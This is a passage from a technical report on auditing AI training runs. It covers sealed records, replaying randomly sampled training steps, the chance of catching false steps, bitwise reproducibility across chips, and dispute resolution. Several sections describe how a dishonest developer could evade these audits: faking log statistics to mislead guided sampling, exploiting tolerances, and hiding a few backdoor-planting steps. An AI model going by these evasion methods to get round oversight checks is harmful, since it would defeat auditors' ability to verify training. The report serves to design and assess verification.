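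So far, the scheme is mostly a proposal. The experiments used models with at most 500,000 parameters, drew all the segments when each run began and did not implement the ledger commitments. The storage figures are the measured size of a checkpoint multiplied by the number of checkpoints each scheme would keep.

### What the commitment proves

An outside commitment proves that certain data existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but a false entry gets the same reliable date as a true one. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration only proves that the issuer produced the statement.

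A commitment also doesn't show that the record is complete, because an issuer can register some statements and hold back others. The IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft about logging access to data, says that establishing completeness requires a second account of the activity from someone else. For a training run, the cloud provider's usage records could serve as this second account. The developer can also make some omissions detectable by registering each run's identifier and specification before the run starts, although this wouldn't reveal a run it never registered. If the developer abandoned a registered run after a bad safety score, the entry would remain in the register without a seal, and the auditor could ask what happened to the run.

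### Runs that nobody committed

If a run finished without outside commitments, a later timestamp cannot rule out earlier changes to its record. For instance, if the example run ended in March and the developer seals its record in December, the record could have been changed during those nine months. The developer should still seal what it has before the auditor draws the sample, because that at least prevents changes aimed at the chosen steps. The audit report should then say that the record has been fixed only since December.

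The auditor can also look for traces of the run that reached outsiders at the time. If the developer published the model in April, other people's dated copies establish what weights the run ended with. A hosted tracking service may have received the losses during training, and a code-hosting company may have received the training scripts. Backups at a cloud provider may include checkpoints with upload times. The auditor should ask these companies directly, as financial auditors do with banks, because the developer may be able to edit or delete what its own accounts show. Each trace can confirm only the part of the record it matches. An old loss curve can expose a rewritten loss column, but it is little help in checking which documents were in the batches.

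For a small model, retraining may be easier. Repeating the example run with proper commitments would cost about $2,340, and the developer could release the new model in place of the old one. Retraining is rarely practical for a leading model that took months to train, so the auditor has to work with the surviving traces and whatever checkpoints the developer kept.

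## Re-running a random sample of training steps

A sealed record can still contain false entries. An auditor can test the entries by repeating some of the training and comparing the results with the record. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original run, so auditors usually test a random sample of steps.

### The replay procedure

The auditor chooses the target steps only after the seal. Suppose the draw selects step 7,342 of the 7-billion-parameter run, which has a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Nobody saved the state at step 7,341, so the auditor has to start from the last checkpoint before the target:

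κ = g⌊(i − 1)/g⌋

where i is the target, g the number of steps between checkpoints, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Here κ is 7,300. Xia and colleagues then proceed roughly as follows:

1. The developer hands over the checkpoint at step 7,300, the batches and entries for steps 7,301 to 7,342, and the salts and proofs that tie them to the seal.
2. The auditor hashes the checkpoint and compares the result with the sealed value.
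3. The auditor loads the checkpoint and runs the 42 steps with the sealed code and settings.
4. After each step, the auditor compares the new state, the batch, the loss, the learning rate and the size of the update with the entry.

In the example this takes about 5 chip-hours.

A missing file counts as a failure, because otherwise a developer could hide a false step by claiming to have lost the checkpoints that would expose it. If the auditor's software crashes, however, Xia and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive. A developer whose checkpoint was damaged by accident may still be able to recover. For example, if the checkpoint at step 7,300 is damaged but the one at step 7,200 survives, the auditor can re-run the 100 steps between them at the developer's expense and compare the hash of the resulting state with the sealed hash. This works only if the re-run reproduces every bit of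 the original state.

Xia and colleagues require an exact match, which they achieved by using the same type of chip and the same software for both runs. Different chips round long sums differently, so other schemes accept small differences. *SciCheck* measures the error of a re-run as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w stands for the weights at the start of the stretch, w′ for the recorded weights at the end, ŵ for the auditor's weights at the end, and ‖ ‖ for distance. If the weights moved a distance of 2 and the auditor finished 0.01 away from the recorded weights, e is 0.005. If the developer skipped the stretch and recorded the same weights at both ends, e is 1. The auditor rejects the stretch if e exceeds a tolerance set from honest re-runs.

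### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

The idea of checking training this way goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that a trainer could use a record of the run to prove it had done the computation behind a model, for example to support a claim of ownership. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier re-runs parts of the log, prioritizing the largest updates. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a proof takes at least as much work as the training itself. Later researchers produced false records that passed tolerance-based checks with less work than honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the robustness of these checks as an unsolved problem.

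Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who want to use less compute than an honest trainer, but a developer that wants to hide its data may be willing to use more. The auditor therefore needs to establish which data produced the weights, however much compute the forger uses within practical limits. They still use re-running as the decisive test, but add less compute-intensive tests that an auditor can apply to every segment between two checkpoints.

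The cheaper tests rely on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a passage d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen passages − loss on d

A high value of M means that the model predicts d better than comparable text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined public checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. On average, M peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a passage, then slowly declined, so an auditor can estimate when that training happened. The effect was clearer in larger models, and in the smallest Pythia model it faded towards the end of training.

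To test the order of the data, the auditor samples passages that the developer lists for one stretch of training and computes how much M rose for each during that stretch. The auditor then counts how many rose by more than the median for training passages in general. If the stated order were no better than a random one, each passage would have an even chance of exceeding the median, and 16 or more out of 20 would do so only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A count of 16 would therefore show that the stated order fits the checkpoint much better than a random one.

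The order matters because Choi and colleagues require the developer to derive both the data order and the starting weights from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document would completely change the order, so if a developer later swapped in a cleaner dataset, the new order would not match its checkpoints.

A related test estimates an upper limit on the share of the listed passages that the developer skipped. In GPT-2 runs that skipped 0, 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a stretch of training, the test distinguished complete stretches from those missing as little as 5 per cent, using 1 per cent of the data. It gave a poor limit for the smallest Pythia model.

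None of these tests reveals passages that the developer left off the list, since the auditor doesn't know which passages to try. In the example, the auditor could confirm that the model was trained on the listed encyclopedia, but not that it was trained on nothing else. Re-running can expose unlisted data. When Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent unlisted program code to one stretch of a GPT-2 run, re-running that stretch gave visibly different weights. The weights had also changed unusually much during that stretch, which would help an auditor decide where to look. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added in a few stretches would go undetected.

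The new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any re-runs. The rule for fixing the order of the data does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its data during training.

### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose a record has N steps, of which k are false, and the auditor samples s different steps at random. There are C(N, s) possible samples, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. A sample misses every false step only if all s of its steps come from the N − k true ones, and there are C(N − k, s) such samples. Since every sample is equally likely, the chance of including at least one false step is

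P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Xia and colleagues give these values for a run of 200 steps with 10 sampled:

| False steps | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% |
| 5 | 22.83% |
| 10 | 40.85% |

The formula assumes that the developer had settled which steps were false before the sample was drawn, and that a false step always fails when the auditor re-runs it.

In a long run, the share of false steps, f, matters more than their number. If the auditor samples only a small part of the run, each draw misses with a probability of about 1 − f, so

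P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which presents a system for auditing fine-tuning, gives the example of a provider that alters 10 per cent of 1,000 blocks of computation. A client who checks only 10 blocks has about a 65 per cent chance of catching the provider.

For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false step, the auditor needs to re-run roughly 3/f randomly chosen steps, where f is the fraction of steps that are false. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 steps in the example run are false, that is about 300 steps (the exact formula gives 294). If only 10 steps are false, the auditor needs to re-run about 2,600, and if only one is false, 9,500.

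### What the re-runs cost

Three hundred steps are only 3 per cent of the run, but the auditor has to re-run far more than that. A random target lies on average 50.5 steps after the preceding checkpoint, counting the target itself:

300 × 50.5 ≈ 15,000 steps

This would take about 1,770 chip-hours, compared with 1,170 for the whole run. Some of the computation is repeated, because on average three targets fall between each pair of checkpoints. If the auditor re-runs each block of 100 steps only once, stopping at the last target, the total falls to about 6,900 steps, which is still more than two-thirds of the run. Xia and colleagues' software checks each target separately, and it re-ran 395 steps when they used it to test every step of a 100-step run.

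To reach a target step, the auditor re-runs the steps since the last checkpoint, which tests those steps too. In a 200-step example with five false steps and a checkpoint every 5 steps, Xia and colleagues calculated that ten random targets would have a 23 per cent chance of including a false step, while the re-runs would have a 55 per cent chance of passing through one. It therefore makes sense to sample whole blocks and check every step in them. How well this works depends on where the false steps are. The table assumes 100 false steps in the example run.

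| Where the 100 false steps lie | Blocks containing any | Blocks to re-run for a 95% chance | Steps re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in every block | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Scattered at random | About 63 | 3 | 300 |
| Ten in each of ten blocks | 10 | 25 | 2,500 |
| All in one block | 1 | 95 | 9,500 |

Sampling whole blocks takes very little compute when the false steps are scattered, but it works poorly when they all lie in one block, because the auditor has to find that block and the developer decides where the false steps go. If the developer trained the model on private medical messages for 100 consecutive steps, it would have used 400 million tokens of them. An auditor who re-ran ten random blocks, using 117 chip-hours, would have a 10 per cent chance of noticing.

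More frequent checkpoints reduce the number of steps the auditor has to re-run. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the same 100 false steps would fall in at least ten of the 1,000 shorter blocks, and the auditor could reach a 95 per cent chance of catching one by re-running about 2,600 steps. But the developer would have to store 98 terabytes of checkpoints instead of 9.8.

For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues invite many independent auditors to re-run individual steps until the group has covered the whole run. They don't rely on a sample because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and a spot-check could miss them. In the example, 100 auditors could each re-run one block for about $23. This suits a model whose data and checkpoints are public. A developer with trade secrets would have to give all of those auditors access, or pay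 one auditor to repeat the entire run.

### ReplayAudit: looking where the record seems odd

Xia and colleagues tested the full procedure on the 100-step run described earlier, in which they had planted three false steps. The provider saved a checkpoint every five steps. After the seal, the auditor's software drew ten targets: steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74. It accepted the first seven, rejected step 35 for its false update size, and stopped there, so it never reached the skipped update at step 51. By then it had re-run 34 steps, including some repeats.

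The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. That is a long time for so few steps, but it includes loading the model and checking files. The result shows that the procedure can work on a real model, but one draw is little evidence of how often it would succeed. Ten steps chosen with equal probability would include at least one of the three false steps only about 27 per cent of the time.

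The software was more likely to select unusual steps. For each step, it measures how far the change in loss and the size of the update are from their medians for the run, then adds the two scores. In this audit, it also scored each step's position in the data. The 15 per cent of steps with the highest scores form a suspicious group. The auditor draws 80 per cent of the sample from this group and the rest from the remaining steps. The scores only guide which steps are re-run, and a step fails only if its re-run disagrees with the record.

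Whether guided sampling helps depends on the kind of cheating. In three 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by four at five steps, and 9 of the 15 altered steps landed in the suspicious group. When they instead skipped five updates per run, only 1 of the 15 skipped steps did. For a 90 per cent chance of selecting a false step, uniform sampling needed 74 targets. Guided sampling needed 19 for the altered learning rates, but for the skipped updates it needed 92 in two of the runs and 33 in the third.

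They then timed complete audits of a 100-step run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each sample was large enough to give at least a 90 per cent chance of selecting a false step.

| Type of cheating | False steps in the suspicious group | Targets, uniform / guided | Median time, uniform / guided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 / 12 | 265 s / 135 s | −49% |
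| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 / 6 | 189 s / 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 / 46 | 265 s / 365 s | +38% |

In the first case, guided sampling cut the number of targets by 68 per cent but the time by only 49 per cent, so the number of targets is a poor measure of the time required.

The savings are also optimistic, because Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes using the positions of the false steps, which a real auditor would not know. They timed the audits on an honest run so that an early rejection would not shorten them. All 29 of these audits passed. In separate tests, audits using either uniform or guided sampling rejected all three dishonest versions.

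A provider can also mislead guided sampling, because it writes the figures used to calculate the scores. When Xia and colleagues replaced the revealing figures with ordinary-looking ones, guided sampling needed 92 targets, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. An auditor should therefore draw a uniform sample that is large enough on its own, then add suspicious steps as extras.

### SciCheck: what statistics can and cannot detect

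If suspicious figures in a training run's log were reliable enough evidence, an auditor could judge the run from the log and skip the re-runs. *SciCheck* tested this on 2,700 training runs, 1,620 in the main experiment and 1,080 in which the researchers changed how the verifier trained its own model. The runs covered three types of small model: one classified particle-physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits.

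The verifier first trains a reference model and records its gradient statistics at every step. Software then compares them with the submitted run's statistics. As a separate check, the verifier re-runs ten random segments of 50 steps each. The dishonest runs had gradients with flipped signs, corrupted training data, or a final part that the trainer never computed.

The results use F1, a score that combines the share of dishonest runs rejected with the share of rejections that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40.

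| Model | F1 | Honest runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 0.966 | 0% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% |

The combined checks rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted data. They missed only some of the fabricated runs, in which the trainer had filled the uncomputed part of the log with slightly altered copies of its genuine statistics. No statistical method in the experiments could reliably tell fabricated runs from honest ones. Given a random one of each, the methods scored the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

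Statistical checks worked better against flipped signs. If the trainer flips a share p of the gradient's signs, one measure of how consistently the gradient points in one direction falls to (1 − 2p)² of its normal value. Flipping 30 per cent of the signs cuts it to 16 per cent, which is easy to detect, but flipping 10 per cent cuts it only to 64 per cent, and the check on this measure missed most of those runs.

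Only the re-runs caught the fabricated runs. If a share f of the segments is fabricated, the chance that all ten sampled segments are genuine is at most (1 − f)¹⁰.

| Share of the run fabricated | Calculated limit on runs that pass | Runs that passed the re-run check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure, 49 per cent, represents 22 of 45 runs of the cats-and-dogs model. In 21 of those runs, the random sample included no fabricated segments. In the other, it included a segment in which the trainer had computed only the first 35 of the 50 steps, but the error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was this loose because the model's calculations varied between honest re-runs. In some cases, the tolerance reached 0.84.

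To catch 95 per cent of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated, the verifier would need to re-run 29 randomly chosen segments. If it re-ran ten, it would have only a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of catching a trainer that tampered with a single segment, depending on the length of the run.

The full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained a full reference model. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. Used alone, the re-runs matched the combined system for two of the models and slightly beat it for the third, with an F1 of 0.922. An auditor who has checkpoints therefore gains little from the statistics, although setting a tolerance still requires some honest re-runs. Larger models might behave differently, and the experiments tried only one way of fabricating a run.

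### Checking gradients, and checking during training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also re-runs randomly chosen intervals, but it compares gradients instead of weights at the end of each interval. It sets the tolerance by running honest training on ten types of chip. With unchanged settings, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest steps. Using a tolerance set on one dataset for another raised this to as much as 1.1 per cent. The check caught every deviation tested in the intervals it re-ran, including when the provider left out a tenth of each batch. The paper does not consider tampering with the optimizer state.

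In one cost estimate for a run of a million steps, having a five-member committee check 5 per cent of the intervals added 14.3 per cent to the computing cost. Saving the training state every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996, though few developers would save every step anyway.

Su and colleagues also require the provider to pay a deposit, which it can lose if it fails the audit. In their example, the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable was about $2,436 when the committee checked 1 per cent of the intervals and $493 when it checked 5 per cent. A deposit could deter a contractor that wants to save on computing, but a developer hiding a dangerous capability may gain much more by cheating than it would lose from any realistic deposit.

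Liu and Sharma check steps during training, while the machines still hold the state before and after each step, so they don't need a large archive of checkpoints. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs randomly chosen updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In the fast version, the auditor has to trust a program on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate or modify that program without breaking the record.

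### What a pass means

If every sampled interval passes, the auditor has shown that those intervals match the sealed record. Xia and colleagues state that this does not establish whether the rest of the history is correct, how much computing the provider used, or how good the final model is. It also does not show that the listed data were harmless.

The auditor can still draw a limited conclusion about the blocks that nobody re-ran. Suppose ten random blocks of the example run all pass. If 25 or more of the 100 blocks had contained a false step, all ten would have passed less than 5 per cent of the time, so falsification on that scale is unlikely. This does not mean the run is 95 per cent likely to be honest. If only one block were false, all ten would pass 90 per cent of the time.

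Whether that is good enough depends on the claim. A customer who paid for 10,000 steps may accept a small risk that the provider skipped a few of them. But even a few steps of training on medical messages would make the developer's claim about its data false, and a few steps could also be enough to plant a backdoor. For claims like these, the auditor has to re-run nearly every step or find other evidence.

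The audit report should therefore state the size of the sample, how and when the auditor drew it, and how much falsification the test could have missed. In the example, the auditor could report that they re-ran 10 of 100 blocks, chosen at random after the seal, and that all of them matched. They should add that the test had at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting false steps only if those steps were spread over at least 25 blocks.

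## Making training steps reproducible on the auditor's hardware

A failed re-run is evidence against the developer only if re-running an honestly recorded step would have produced a match. With ordinary training software it often would not, because chips round almost every result and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. A single differing bit changes the hash of the whole state.

### Why an honest re-run can differ

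FP16, a 16-bit number format, goes up to 65,504, and near that limit it can store only every 32nd whole number. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add three numbers in this format, a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. FP16 has no such number and rounds it to −65,504, so the 1 disappears.

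A training step contains many long sums, and chips split them up in different ways. In a second example, Badash and colleagues use a matrix multiplication to compute 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. The exact answer is 0.002, but they report 0 on one NVIDIA chip, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. The results differ because the chips' circuits keep different numbers of digits. Before adding, the circuits line up all the terms with the largest one and cut off everything below a certain binary place. According to the paper's own measurements, the last place kept beside 65,504 is worth about 0.00195 on the A100's generation of chips and about 0.00098 on the newer Hopper generation, so the two small terms are cut off on the older chips but survive on Hopper. By these rules an A100 should also give 0, so the paper may have named the wrong chip, but the two generations do differ.

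Donaghy and colleagues had to deal with several other sources of difference when they trained OPEN-1B.

| Source | Why results differ | Fix in OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Long sums | Chips split them in different ways | Use one fixed order everywhere |
| Fused operations | Some programs round a × b + c once, others round after each operation | Always round twice |
| Very small numbers | Apple's graphics chips turn them into zero; NVIDIA's normally keep them | Turn them into zero everywhere |
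| Random numbers | The same seed gives different numbers on different chips | Compute each number from the seed and its position |
| Batches | Changing the number of chips changes which texts go together | Define the order of the data without reference to the cluster |
| Communication | The order in which machines add their gradients depends on the network's layout | Fix that order too |
| Averages | Processors divide, while NVIDIA's chips multiply by a rounded reciprocal | Multiply by the reciprocal everywhere |

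Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after the multiplication, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. If it uses a fused operation, it rounds only at the end and the answer is 0.0001. The compiler usually chooses between the two, so the same training code can give either answer.

### Exact re-runs on matching hardware

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and bitwise reproducible if it gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most training libraries provides only determinism.

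Deterministic training may be enough for an auditor who can rent the same type of chip as the developer. Xia and colleagues re-ran 2,100 fine-tuning steps on matching hardware and software, and every step matched bit for bit. The steps came from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (900 steps each) and one with 14 billion (300 steps). Deterministic training did not noticeably harm the two smaller models, whose next-token accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary training.

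The training time that deterministic arithmetic added depended heavily on the length of the training passages:

| Passage length in tokens | Added time, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Added time, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| 1,024 | 36.6% | 25.3% |
| 2,048 | 77.4% | 49.5% |

Hashing and record-keeping raised these figures only slightly, the highest from 77.4 to 78.6 per cent. A developer who finds the total too high would therefore barely reduce it by recording less.

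These were all LoRA fine-tuning runs. Pretraining often uses passages longer than 2,048 tokens and adds up gradients from many machines, so its overhead could be quite different. The auditor also needs the right chips, which are easy to get a month after training but may no longer be available to rent eight years later. Xia and colleagues considered integer arithmetic, which can give the same results on CPUs and GPUs, but in their tests the model's values exceeded the format's range.

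### OPEN-1B and reproducibility across hardware

OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, is the most complete attempt so far at the stronger property. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips in six machines. Training took 80,957 steps and nearly 28 days of computing. Gensyn then published the data, the training code, a hash for every step, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a program that lets outsiders re-run steps on NVIDIA chips, ordinary processors or Apple computers.

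The outsider's machine must first process the same text as the cluster. Gensyn's software cuts the training data into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, and each window's contents depend only on the seed and the lists of data files. On a cluster with R chips, window m goes to the chip whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Window 130 would go to chip 34 on a cluster of 48 and to chip 10 on a cluster of 24, but it would contain the same text on both. A machine with one chip processes all the windows of a step in turn.

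It also has to add up the gradients in the cluster's order. Each of the six machines adds the gradients of its eight chips one after another, and the machines then combine their totals in pairs:

g = ((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

The replay program computes the share of each of the 48 chips in turn and adds the results in the same order and grouping as the original run, so the record has to include the cluster's layout for every stretch of training. A small change in the order is enough to prevent an exact match. When Donaghy and colleagues summed part of the gradients on one device and compared the total with the one from NVIDIA's standard communication software, the two differed by about one part in 10¹¹, which is negligible for training but changes the hash.

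Engineering problems split the run into seven stretches. Each restart repeated some steps, so Gensyn could compare their hashes with those from the first time the steps ran. This is a useful test of determinism, but only on Gensyn's own cluster, so it provides little evidence about other hardware.

Reproducibility made training much slower. The speeds below are in thousands of tokens per second, without any hashing.

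| Software and number format | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288 | 1,136 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 23.6 | 129.1 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit (used for OPEN-1B) | 42.1 | 217.5 |

On six machines, the reproducible software was 5.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, compared with 6.8 times slower on one. The gap narrowed mainly because PyTorch lost more of its speed to the cluster's slow network, so a developer with a better network would probably see a slowdown closer to 6.8 times. Hashing added about 6 seconds to each step. With hashing on, as in the actual run, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, while PyTorch without hashing processed 6.7 times as many. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the added time by computing the hashes on the graphics chips instead of copying the data to the main processor first.

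Multiplying the cost by 5.2 would raise the price of the 7-billion-parameter example run from $2,340 to about $12,000, and would add more than $400 million to a $100 million run.

The model's quality suffered as well. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks on which OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, averaged 31.9 after pretraining. Donaghy and colleagues attribute this to the training budget, since OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens. The 8-bit arithmetic, which they chose to recover some speed, may also have contributed. They trained the same design on the same data with ordinary 16-bit PyTorch, and the two runs' losses had diverged by about 0.2 nats by the end.

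An auditor can re-run a step on a single chip, but slowly. Judging by the one-machine speed, an H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step, and a consumer chip would need longer. Checking a random step would take an H100 more than 12 hours on average, because the auditor must also re-run the steps since the last checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take one H100 about 880 days. If about 810 auditors with one H100 each re-ran a block of 100 steps, each would need a little over a day.

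Donaghy and colleagues do not report a completed outside audit. Nobody appears to have published one by early December 2026, although volunteers may have checked individual steps through Gensyn's audit app.

An outside audit would be worth more if it did not depend on Gensyn's software. The paper describes RepOps, the library that performs the reproducible arithmetic, as proprietary, even though Gensyn released the training code. An auditor should find out whether they may read the library's source and compile it themselves. If they can only run a compiled copy, the re-run is close to a self-check, because a library that secretly altered one batch would alter it the same way on the auditor's computer, and the hashes would match. An independent programmer could instead write a second version from the published rules. It could be slow and simple because it would only have to reproduce a few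 steps.

Gensyn also has a commercial interest in a good result. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a fee-charging prediction market that relies on AI decisions anyone can re-run bit for bit, and a development company that builds auditable models. The paper's speed and benchmark figures are easier to believe because they are hardly flattering, but the claim that strangers' machines get the same hashes needs outside confirmation.

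### Settling a disagreement

If a re-run fails, the developer may say that the auditor made the mistake. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee with little computing power can decide who is right. The team, most of whom work at Gensyn, designed it for a client who gives the same job to two or more providers and receives different results.

Suppose two companies train the 7-billion-parameter example model and end up with different weights. The referee compares their hashes at each of the 100 checkpoints and finds that they agree at step 7,300 but not at step 7,400. Both companies re-run those 100 steps and hash the state after each one, and their hashes first differ at step 7,342. They then send hashes for every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication, along with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation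 where the two companies' hashes differ.

If the companies performed different operations, the referee checks which one the agreed model design calls for. If they used different inputs, the referee asks each for a proof that its input came from the checkpoint or from an earlier operation that both accept. The referee has to repeat the calculation only if the operation and inputs are the same. Repeating that single operation takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints in each round of comparison, the companies would re-run less than 6 per cent of the training.

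Verde guarantees the right answer only if at least one of the companies is honest. If both submit the same false result, no dispute arises, and if they submit different false results, the referee will accept one of them. Hiring a second company for the whole run also doubles the cost. In an audit, though, the auditor can replace the second company and re-run only the sampled blocks. A regulator could then settle a dispute over a failed block without a cluster of its own.

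Arun and colleagues built the first version of RepOps so that honest parties would get identical results, which the method requires. It worked on one graphics chip at a time, with 32-bit numbers. Training a model with about a billion parameters took 67 per cent longer than with ordinary software on an A100, and 374 per cent longer on an older chip with less memory. OPEN-1B's slowdown was fivefold, but the 67 per cent was measured against a slower baseline, because the ordinary software also had to use 32-bit numbers, which these chips process much more slowly than 16-bit ones.

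Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed an alternative in 2024. The developer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in close cases so that the auditor can round the same way. Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but the rounding records take up 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or 180 gigabytes over 10,000 steps. Arun and colleagues object that the method fails if an error ever spreads beyond the extra digits, which nobody can rule out.

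With Hawkeye, the developer does not have to change its training arithmetic. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers into NVIDIA's matrix circuits and worked out from the results how the circuits add. The A100's generation, for example, adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while Hopper chips add all sixteen at once. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The researchers then wrote a program that follows these rules on an ordinary processor. It matched the chips exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices, and they report the same success with large ones.

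Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor can tolerate a slow program because it has to run only once. But the present version is still far too slow for whole training steps. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns took a laptop-class processor about 50 seconds, or roughly 2.7 billion operations per second. One step of the example run takes 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the same processor would need nearly two years. The program is much better suited to the last stage of Verde, where the referee repeats one disputed multiplication. It can't yet reproduce a whole model, the attention calculations in a language model, or results from other manufacturers' chips. Badash and colleagues tested it against small programs of their own, and the libraries developers normally use may divide up large matrices differently.

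### Exact matching or a tolerance

Accepting small differences avoids most of these drawbacks. The developer can train at full speed, and the auditor can use whatever chips are available. A tolerance is also the only option for many existing runs, because their developers never switched on deterministic mode.

But a dishonest developer can exploit the same leeway. Suppose the weights move a distance of 2 in each block of 100 steps, and the auditor accepts a difference of 0.01 per block. Rounding errors from honest training point in all directions, so over 100 blocks they would typically add up to about 0.1. A developer who pushes the weights the same way in every block could shift them by 1, half the distance they move in a block, and pass every test. This estimate ignores how training reacts to each push, which could shrink or enlarge the shift. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances because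 of such accumulated changes. Badash and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the usual tolerances withstand a provider that deliberately exploits them.

A comparison that allows a tolerance can also miss small additions to the data. In the example run, a private medical message would be one of about 400,000 documents in a block, and its effect on the weights could easily be smaller than the tolerance. An exact comparison would almost certainly reveal it.

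Exact matching can't show why a mismatch occurred, because a harmless software update and a forged step both produce an unrelated hash. After a mismatch, the auditor should measure the distance between the two sets of weights. A tiny distance together with a documented software change suggests an innocent explanation, while a distance as large as the weights moved during the block suggests that nobody computed the recorded steps. To avoid disputes over mismatches, the developer and auditor should re-run a short test on the auditor's machines before the real training starts, and record the chip type, software versions and cluster layout that gave a match.

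For a claim about computing power, it is usually enough for the auditor's recomputed weights to match the recorded ones within a tolerance, because a developer that skips enough steps to save significant money leaves a large gap between the two. Claims about training data or backdoors call for an exact match. The cheapest way to get one is to train in deterministic mode and have the auditor rent the same type of chip. Slower arithmetic that is reproducible on any hardware costs five to seven times as much, so it makes sense mainly for small models or when many outsiders with different machines are expected to take part. A developer could also use it only for a short stage that matters to the claim, such as safety training.

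## Verifying records that cannot be shown to the auditor

ReplayAudit shows the auditor the checkpoints and batches behind each tested step. But a developer may refuse to hand over its most valuable weights, and it may have no right to share licensed texts or personal data. Redacting the export doesn't help, because nobody can repeat a step without all of its inputs. Xia and colleagues leave private verification to future work.

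An auditor can test a confidential record without taking a copy away. The auditor can work on the developer's premises, or both sides can use a data centre they trust. A secure chip can also run the test and sign the result, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof.

### Inspection on site and trusted data centres

On the developer's premises, the auditor can re-run steps as usual and leave with only notes and a verdict. Re-running ten random blocks of the 7-billion-parameter example run would take 117 chip-hours, or about $234 of computing. If the developer supplies both the computer and the software, however, the re-run is little better than a self-check. The auditor should therefore compile the replay program themselves and include a trial with one deliberately altered batch, to confirm that the trial fails. The developer also takes a risk, because the auditor will remember confidential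 details such as the data mixture, and the terms of access have to address this.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments could check each other's AI projects. It argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and describes a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, where a verifier re-runs part of the declared work. In the example, the developer would send an encrypted 98-gigabyte checkpoint and the data for one block. The centre would re-run the block on the same type of chip, release only the verdict, and wipe its disks.

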